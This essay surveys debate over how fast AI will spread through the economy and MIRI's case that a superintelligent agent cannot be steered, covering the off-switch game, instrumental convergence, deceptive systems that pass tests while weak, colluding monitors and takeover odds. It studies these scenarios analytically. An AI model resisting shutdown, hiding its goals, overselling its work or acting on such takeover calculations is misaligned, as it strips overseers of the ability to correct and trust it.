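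Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. For instance, a model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's daily work, which involves different tasks.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it. He gives the example of self-driving cars, where each improvement let the car drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next improvement. Developers could expand each round only a little for safety reasons, and the process took over two decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, also discusses whether anyone can develop AGI in isolation from the real world.

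In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, when a company makes a feature available, from diffusion, when people work it into what they do. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which write out intermediate steps, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. But they add that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the thinking model automatically. That rise weakens their argument that diffusion lags behind deployment, because when the obstacle is habit or having to pick a model from a menu, a company can remove it for hundreds of millions of people in one update.

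People who expect AI to change the economy slowly mainly compare it to factory electrification. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* recounts that owners who replaced only the engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. According to an IMF article (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam had also been slow to raise productivity, with gains arriving only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small share of the economy.

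These cases show that reorganisation can delay the benefits of a technology for decades, but we can't infer from them how long the delay will be for AI. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, whereas most office workers already have the computers they need to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. The choice of precedent also matters. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good one, but he would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which wasn't driven by any radical new technology, and to the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded early.

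### The reply from AI 2027

The AI Futures Project answers the essay point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow diffusion came from about fifty uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most of these programs still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, and that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a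 doctor can just type a treatment plan into ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a very different figure from an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys almost certainly measure different things. "Used for clinical decisions" could cover anything from checking a dose once to consulting a model about every patient, so neither number shows how much medicine has changed.

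The point about aggressive users is a good one where they can act alone, but weaker where a slow institution delays them. A drug company that uses AI to design molecules in a week still has to wait for the clinical trial, however keen it is.

AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. It concedes that industry will face more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories, but argues that early adoption by those three groups would be enough to change the world. It notes that 51% of surveyed government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and that the US Defense Department had signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies. Those figures show high-level interest, though a contract is better evidence that AI is being deployed than that its use has spread.

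The group answers the lesson from self-driving cars by pointing out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. If AI needs two decades, that is because it learns inefficiently from data, which developers may fix. This seems right about learning, but testing is a separate delay. Serious accidents are rare, so even if the software learned to drive in an afternoon, a developer would need an enormous number of test miles to show that it is safer than a person. Societies license teenagers after a short test partly because a bad driver can crash only one car, whereas the same software fault could be in a million cars.

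### What the adoption figures count

Depending on the survey, AI is either spreading faster than almost any earlier technology or still missing from most firms. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* takes the first view, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. By May 2026, 62% of people in the United States reported using generative AI for work or personal purposes, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

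Narayanan and Kapoor object that the growth in ChatGPT's first two months came from curious people trying a free product, and that it had only about 200 million users a year later. The number of users kept growing after that, but their better objection is about how much people use AI. In August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

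In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a special set of AI questions that the US Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI. Use was narrow, with 57% of adopters using AI in three or fewer functions. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

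These figures aren't directly comparable with older ones because the Census Bureau changed its question. It used to ask whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, which would have left out a bakery that used it only to write advertisements. The new question covers any business function, so part of the apparent jump in late 2025 came from the wording. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that, under the new wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That growth is steady, but at half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years for AI use to reach half of all firms.

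Companies' use of AI has grown more than its reported effect on their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Fewer than four in ten respondents reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than the year before. This fits the early years of electrification better than a sudden transformation. It doesn't prove that AI is useless, because firms that have only just bought agents might not expect a profit yet, and competition can force firms to pass gains on to customers.

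### Programmers as an early test

AI should have had its largest effect by now in software, because the models are good at programming and programmers adopted them early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging.) Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

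Other changes at the company may have caused some of the increase, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted the tools and then kept growing with use.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted estimated average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows over time. They describe the company as a near-best case, since it put no limit on AI spending. The monthly bill for one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

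Adoption raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The gap resembles the difference between a factory built for electric motors and one converted from steam, although the newer collections also used more modern programming tools, which may explain part of it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more finished releases.

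More new apps also appeared in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet; the data cannot show which. The study also does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where many of the benefits could be.

A 30% increase in releases is a large effect for a new tool's first few years, but it is much smaller than the amount of code would suggest. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still perform.

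### Why speeding up half a process disappoints

If a process has two equally long steps, one after the other, and AI makes the first ten times as fast but leaves the second unchanged, the whole process takes 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 of its original time. It therefore runs 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. The table shows what happens if AI improves further, or if some of the work can skip the second step.

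| First step | Second step | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times faster | Unchanged | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Takes no time at all | Unchanged | 0.50 | 2 |
| Ten times faster | Three-quarters of the work skips it | 0.175 | 5.7 |
| Ten times faster | All of the work skips it | 0.05 | 20 |

A perfect AI in the first step of a process would save barely more time than a good one, because the other steps would take just as long. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor claim that more capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. They add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the steps AI is good at, so the slow steps now make up a larger share of the total time.

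Demirer and colleagues estimate how strongly this applies to software. They find an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. The number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. In a simplified case where the two inputs count equally, the amount of human work stays fixed and AI multiplies the first input by *x*, this elasticity gives:

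output = (½ · x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

If *x* is 2.8, the increase in saved code changes that the study found, output rises by 24%. If *x* is infinite, output rises by 26%. Equal weights are assumed for simplicity, but any weights would produce some ceiling.

Both calculations assume that work must keep passing through the slow step. Drexler argues that people can bypass slow steps as well as speed up fast ones, and the last two rows of the table show how much depends on whether he is right.

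The company that He and colleagues studied did get around one bottleneck, human review of code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company mostly solved this by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

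The company gained speed, and nothing obviously broke. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes than before, and follow-up fixes gave no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But neither measure would reveal a security hole nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

Whether a slow step can be skipped depends largely on why it is there. A firm loses nothing by dropping a form that nobody reads. A drug trial takes years because researchers have to observe the drug's effects on people over that time, and a company that skipped it would know less about those effects. Many steps fall between these two cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that regulation and competition will keep many of them in place. They point to law, where both sides in a dispute can use AI to produce more documents without resolving the case any sooner.

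### AI research as a possible exception

The slow steps matter less if AI companies can avoid them in their own research. AI Futures Project relies on this possibility more than on any claim about ordinary firms. AI companies are lightly regulated, good at using AI and able to try a new model before anyone else. If they use each model to build a better one, capabilities could grow very fast while organizations in the rest of the economy are still writing procurement rules.

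There is some evidence that this process has begun. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% is also a share of work, not a measure of speed. If it were a share of working time and Claude's part took no time, the work would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The share has grown quickly, so the same calculation could give a very different answer in a year.

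Even a much larger share would not guarantee explosive progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two ideas that people often conflate as "recursive self-improvement". A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, which has long been true of AI and arguably of most technologies. In self-sustaining acceleration, which is much rarer, AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used for training.

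An invented example shows the difference. Suppose AI's ability doubles in twelve months, and each further doubling requires twice as much research as the last because the easier ideas are gone. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times faster, the next one takes 16 months, so progress slows even though AI is improving AI. If each doubling makes research three times faster, the next one takes 8 months and the one after that a little over 5. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. That is impossible, so something would have to slow the process eventually, and the important question is how capable AI would be by then.

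AI research has its own slow steps, because researchers have to train models and run experiments to find out whether an idea works. An AI that writes the code instantly still has to wait for the chips to run it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more that the field tends to crowd around popular ideas, as it did when it neglected neural networks for decades, and they doubt that more papers mean proportionally more progress. AI Futures Project agrees that AI research might get stuck on established ideas but sees little sign of this so far. It also denies that its forecast requires a sudden jump, since growth can be continuous and still very steep.

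Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to overcome the external obstacles too, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Officials might welcome that help and remain free to refuse it, or the system might be so persuasive that they had little real ability to refuse. In the second case AI would change the world quickly, but some of the slow institutions it overcame would be ones people rely on to keep it in check.

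## The argument that a superintelligent agent cannot be steered

If AI does become far more capable than people, and firms do put it to work, somebody still has to keep it doing what they intend. The best-known argument that nobody could comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades. They made it in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, a long essay that both men reviewed, makes much the same case. Set out as premises, it runs:

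1. An AI capable enough to count as superintelligent will pursue goals persistently, changing its plans when something gets in the way.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so great intelligence will not by itself give a system good goals.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goal its developers intended.
4. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to resist correction or shutdown.
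5. People cannot check work that is far beyond their own ability.
6. Developers can safely test their methods only on weaker systems, and those methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to take over.

If all six are true, a developer who builds a superintelligent agent will probably lose control of it.

Other readers divide the case differently. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, counts three explicit premises and two implicit ones, and argues that the book proves a fair bit less than it claims. Kraus (2025) divides the case into three questions in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain its premises, which is a good reason to take them one at a time.

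### No method, or no method yet

The claim that a superintelligent agent cannot be steered can mean that no method could ever steer it, or only that current methods would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second claim, arguing that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). MIRI expects that AI could in principle be built without the defects it describes, but thinks that finding out how could take several generations of researchers.

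The premises can't support the stronger claim, because people might learn to train, check and test AI systems better. That claim would need something like a mathematical proof. Yampolskiy comes closer to it, since he rules out any permanent guarantee of safety.

Several writers defend neither version. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review the arguments for an audience of philosophers in *Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that the main questions are unsettled. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats steering as a hard problem that people may or may not solve. Bales and colleagues cite his earlier estimate that an AI catastrophe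 is more than 10% likely by 2070.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't step in soon. For an argument with six premises to support that figure, each premise would need a more than 98% chance of being true, given the ones before it. If each had a 90% chance, the chance of all six being true would be only 53%. This calculation gives a minimum for the risk, because people could also lose control in ways the argument doesn't describe, such as by gradually handing decisions over to AI. Even so, modest doubts about a few premises are enough to account for the difference between Grace's conclusion and MIRI's.

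### Whether capable systems pursue goals

MIRI argues that a system able to solve long problems would persist in its goals, because solving a long problem and pursuing a goal are essentially the same thing. During a year-long building project, suppliers go bankrupt and permits arrive late, and a system that lost track of the project whenever this happened would never finish it. Stockfish, the top chess program, shows similar persistence on a small scale, changing its plan whenever the opponent spoils it but always playing to win. MIRI uses "goal" only to describe this kind of behaviour, without implying feelings or desires.

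If MIRI is right, the growing time horizons that METR measures are also a rough sign of growing persistence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells an example from the book. Testers asked OpenAI's o1 model to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but they had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task. This behaviour is useful in an assistant, but a system that treats whatever blocks its goal as an obstacle would treat a person who got in its way as one too.

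Grace replies that "goal-directed" covers very different systems. A utility maximiser, at one extreme, always takes whatever action scores highest on a fixed measure of how good outcomes are. What she calls a weak pseudo-agent, at the other, tends to bring about a result without searching for new ways to do so. She imagines a robot that keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of "if this, then that" rules. Those rules would not lead it to invent a strange new way to keep the house tidy, or to make itself more single-minded.

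She also doubts that the market favours maximisers. If they are as hard to use safely as the pessimists think, customers will notice the smaller accidents and buy something easier to control. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow predictable rules over those who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

The robot works because a designer can anticipate most of what happens in a house. MIRI's point applies best to work where nobody can write the rules in advance, and companies want AI for that work too. Grace seems right that there is a spectrum and that the market won't push systems all the way along it. Neither she nor MIRI has an estimate of how far along it a system must be to run a research project for a year, which is an empirical question.

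Some pessimists add a "coherence argument" that capable systems will move towards the dangerous end. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can offer it three swaps in turn, leaving it with the fruit it started with and three pence less. They argue that a capable agent would avoid such losses, and that the way to do so is to maximise a consistent measure of value.

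Bales and colleagues note that the philosopher Elliott Thornley and Bales himself have disputed the last step, because avoiding exploitation is less directly connected to maximising than it looks. For instance, the agent could stop the trader by refusing to pay for any fruit it had already given up, even though its ranking would still be inconsistent. Grace adds that an agent that tries to repair its preferences may only move the inconsistency elsewhere. Coherence arguments therefore give some reason to expect pressure towards consistency, but little indication of how strong that pressure is.

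Carlsmith is more specific about what a system would need before it could seek power in the way the argument predicts. It would have to make plans, act on them, stick to them long enough to carry them out, and consider going rogue as one option. Its motives would have to concern results in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. For example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little reason to break into other people's computers for extra processing power, even if that would help in principle.

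Carlsmith thinks AI companies are already aiming for most of these properties, because a good AI employee would have them. He is less sure about the long period, since many valuable tasks are short, though some, such as "help this company grow over the next five years", are not. He also thinks AI systems that lack some of these properties could do a great deal of useful work. So the persistence premise is probably true of the AI employee that companies want to build, but it doesn't follow that it must be true of every very capable system.

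### Intelligence does not choose the goal

The second premise, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that an arbitrarily intelligent agent can have more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at finding effective means to an end, so the thesis doesn't conflict with the impression that wise people want better things than foolish ones. A chess program, for example, scores possible positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reversed the sign of the scores, the program would be equally skilful at losing.

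The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence. But they argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a broader kind, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. They also argue that an AI with that ability would not keep an arbitrary goal. They therefore think the pessimistic argument relies on two different meanings of "intelligence", one to support the orthogonality thesis and the other to show that AI is dangerous.

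Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change of heart. That reply seems sufficient. The danger also doesn't seem to require reflection, because a system that is very good at hacking, persuasion and weapon design could do enormous harm just by being good at achieving its goals.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has a better objection, which is that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and developers don't choose goals at random. Human intentions, training data and the limits of the technology all narrow down what a real system will aim at. The thesis removes one reason for comfort, the hope that a clever enough machine would work out what is right and do it. But pessimists still need the premise about training to show that actual systems will have bad goals.

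### What training installs

MIRI describes AI systems as "grown" because developers reward behaviour instead of writing goals. It divides the resulting difficulty into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would be safe if a very capable system pursued it, and inner alignment is getting any particular goal into the system at all. King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, had an outer alignment problem. MIRI thinks developers are in a worse position than Midas because they have no reliable way to give a system the goal they choose.

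Bales and colleagues describe simple systems that have shown both kinds of failure. In a boat-racing game, developers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded the system for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them without finishing the race. In another game, a system learned to collect apples, avoid monsters, and pick up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a level with no monsters, it went on wasting time on shields. The reward in this game was reasonable, but nothing in the training levels distinguished seeking shields for protection from seeking them for their own sake.

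Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and produced a species that likes sweetness. Once people could make their own food, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. In the same way, a system rewarded in training for making people express approval might, with enough power, find that it could get more approval by drugging them.

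The analogy is imperfect in ways that favour developers. MIRI itself says that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also notice an unwanted preference in a model and retrain it, which no one could do for early humans.

Grace objects that people's values differ, so "human values" cover a region, and an AI whose goals differed slightly from any one person's might still be inside it. Imperfect training therefore leads to doom only if the error is large enough, and she suspects it may be small. Yudkowsky once argued that value is "fragile" because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a future in which the same pleasant moment repeats forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose isn't a normal face either, but face-generating models hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as a person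 writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but a model that learns from a vast number of examples makes different and usually smaller errors.

This is a good reply to the worry that nobody could describe human values to a machine, but a weaker one to the worry about inner alignment. A model asked to produce a face succeeds if the face is convincing, but convincing answers about ethics show only that a model can predict what people approve of. MIRI notes that a system could answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having human values. Grace acknowledges that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share the developers' aims, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. She assumes this doesn't happen when she estimates that the error is small.

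Much of the disagreement about training is therefore about how often it produces pretenders. Experiments on AI systems are better evidence on this than the examples of sucralose and faces, which don't show how often it happens.

### Reasons to resist, and reasons not to

Steve Omohundro and Bostrom gave the standard reasons for expecting instrumental convergence, in which systems with very different goals have reason to use the same means. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or rent computers. It would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since, in Stuart Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". And it would have a reason to stop its developers from giving it a different goal, because that would lead to fewer theorems.

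The thesis has exceptions. An agent whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for money. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could be unable to control its improved successor's goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several of the proposed means and found that some are plausibly convergent and others are not, but he assumed that the AI's goals are drawn at random from all possible goals. Bales and colleagues argue that both Gallow and the pessimists should pay more attention to the goals that training is likely to produce.

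Grace's more basic objection is that having a reason to take over the universe is not the same as having a sufficient reason. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would probably help her find it, but conquest is so difficult and takes so many resources that it never makes sense as a way to get there. Conquest would be easier for an AI than for her, but the pessimist has to show that it would be easy enough to change from an absurd plan into an obviously worthwhile one.

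Carlsmith's account of incentives makes this precise. He compares a system's best plan for going rogue with its best plan for behaving, and one can write the comparison as a formula, although he doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that the rogue plan succeeds, *A* the value to the system of the power it would gain (ambition), *I* its dislike of what it would have to do on the way (inhibition), *F* its dislike of failing, and *S* its satisfaction with behaving. Going rogue is rational for it if

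p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and go on the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values the money and new life at 60, lying and stealing at −20, getting caught at −80 in total, and keeping her job at 10. If her chance of success is 50%, theft has an expected value of −20, so she keeps her job. Theft becomes her better option only when her chance of success exceeds 75%. Even below that threshold, the money and new life give her a reason to steal. Instrumental convergence establishes only that an AI has a reason of this kind, not that acting on it is the AI's best option.

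Carlsmith thinks the classic argument assumes a superintelligence that could take over very easily and in many ways. Its probability of success, *p*, would then be close to 1, so the risk of failure would hardly deter it. It could also choose the route that conflicts least with its inhibitions, which reduces their weight, *I*. Even a slight preference for having the power would be enough to motivate a takeover. The conclusion follows fairly easily, but it depends on a large assumption.

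MIRI defends it by asking readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people do, getting through about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI accepts that slow experiments would hold them back, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. Grace, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks that people owe little of their power to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks to billions of other people and the knowledge inherited from earlier generations. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that an AI somewhat cleverer than any person would be no match for a whole society.

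Grace's argument holds for one moderately superhuman system but is weaker for millions of copies, and she accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and working together. Carlsmith expects that other strong AI systems, including earlier models at the same company, would be available to help restrain the first superintelligence. But people who depend on some AI systems to restrain others are in trouble if the restraining systems also go rogue.

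Grace also tests the whole argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual can, so the argument seems to imply that they will destroy us. Since they haven't, the pessimist must name a relevant difference. Two obvious candidates are that a corporation consists of people who can refuse, resign or report it, and that it thinks no faster than they do. These differences are real, but relying on them makes the conclusion depend less on goals in general and more on the size of the gap in ability between AI and humans.

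### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The obvious way to make an agent corrigible is to leave its goal alone and adjust its scoring so that it loses nothing by shutting down. In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues found that this approach at best makes the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent won't resist being shut down, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

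In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a positive reason for a machine to let a person switch it off. In their model, a machine is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the switch. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

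Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the machine acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The person's decision gives the machine information it lacks. The table also includes a person who makes the wrong choice one time in five, and a machine that is certain the action is worth +10.

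| The machine's belief | The person | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | Never errs | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | Errs one time in five | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Certain of +10 | Never errs | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain of +10 | Errs one time in five | 10 | 0 | 8 |

A machine that is uncertain of a person's preferences does best by deferring to that person, even if the person is fallible. If the machine is certain, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational person and loses 2 by deferring to a fallible one, so it no longer has a reason to leave the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a machine never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, but that a machine certain of the person's preferences will defer only if the person is perfectly rational.

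Most real cases lie in between. If the person errs one time in five, deferring is the machine's best option when it estimates the chance of +10 at between 33% and 89%. Below 33% it does better to switch itself off, and above 89% it does better to act. If the person errs one time in a hundred, the upper limit rises to 99.5%.

For a machine whose beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for its incentive to defer:

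Δ = σ² × (the person's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the machine)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow an action as it gets better. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if the off switch were triggered at random. Deferring is worthwhile only when the person's choices carry enough information to make up for that loss. The paper's example of a case where they don't is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where an off switch would be irresponsible.

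The toddler example is a reason to doubt that this result would apply to a superintelligence. As a machine becomes more capable, it may grow more certain about what people want and find more mistakes in their judgement, and both changes reduce its incentive to defer. Developers could make the machine less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same fine balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person's rationality is limited, the machine must be uncertain if it is to leave the switch alone, but uncertainty may not be enough.

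Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the machine in their model can learn about the person's preferences only from whether the person presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

The model is a counterexample to the claim that every capable agent must resist shutdown. But the machine in it is already trying to do what is best for the person, and according to the premise about training, developers don't know how to give a machine that goal. A machine that was instead uncertain how best to make paperclips would learn nothing useful from a person's objections.

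### Work that nobody can check

MIRI notes that training a model on people's ratings already encourages flattery and style over substance, and expects the method to break down completely once people can't understand the solutions they are rating. OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. The problem may begin well before superintelligence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

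In the off-switch game, the person errs more often when the work is harder. With the original odds of 60% and 40%, each additional ten percentage points of error lowers the value of deferring by 1.4, and that value reaches zero when the person errs 43% of the time. Beyond that point, the machine would do better to switch itself off than to defer.

The premise doesn't hold in general, though, because some work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check however hard it was to produce. Carlsmith adds that AI can help people check. Looking for hidden weaknesses in a program, or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious, doesn't require an AI with long-term goals, so the checker needn't be the dangerous kind of agent.

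He still expects that keeping a superintelligence away from dangerous options would take a lot of work at roughly its own level. If other agents do that work, they might collude with the system they are supposed to watch. MIRI rejects plans to use unaligned AI to help align superintelligence for similar reasons. It also warns that training a model not to show dangerous thoughts may teach the model to hide them.

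The premise is most convincing for work whose results take years to appear and can't be formally tested, such as an economic strategy or a plan for governing a country. People could refuse to delegate such work to AI, but it is some of the work they would most like help with.

### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is the gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could succeed if it tried. Developers can learn from mistakes made before, but a mistake made after may leave nobody to learn from it. Their book's online supplement, quoted in a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to choosing a dictator. You could test your co-worker Bob by making him mock dictator of a small town, but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job,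 so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

The supplement acknowledges that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as they have with space probes, when they have a strong theory of what they are building. It argues that nobody has such a theory of AI, which is again a claim about present methods.

The post's main objection is that the book assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. In the discussion below the post, an alignment researcher expects a long series of Bobs that will do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then manage teams. Perhaps one will be the real mayor of a town before any runs a country. People would get no warning only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks that if people fail, they will have "had many shots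 and missed them all".

Many people who build the systems now hold this view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. It reports that fewer people now expect to have only one attempt, although Yudkowsky still fears there won't be time for more. One reader of MIRI's essay estimated that three years of work with roughly human-level systems, before anyone had an obviously superintelligent one, would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

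Gradual progress provides more evidence, though pessimists sometimes write as if it provided none. A method that has worked on ten generations of models is more likely to work on the eleventh than an untried method. One commenter compares this to a machine built in America, which usually still works in Australia. Anyone arguing that the method will fail has to show that conditions will change in a way that affects it.

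Pessimists answer that the incentive to behave changes, as in Carlsmith's example of an employee. She is honest when her chance of success is 50% or 70%, and an employer who tested her at both levels would see no sign of what she would do at 80%. An AI with a similar threshold would pass every test it took while it was weak. More frequent tests or smoother progress would not help unless developers could convince the system that it had a real chance of taking over, or could read its motives directly.

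However, different systems would presumably need different odds of success before they misbehaved. Some would foolishly try at 10%, and their failures would warn everyone else. Each failure makes the next model safer if developers find and correct its cause. But if they only train away the misbehaviour they can see, they may remove the impatient systems and keep the patient ones, and their record of successful tests would look the same in either case.

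## Whether mathematics shows that superintelligence is uncontrollable

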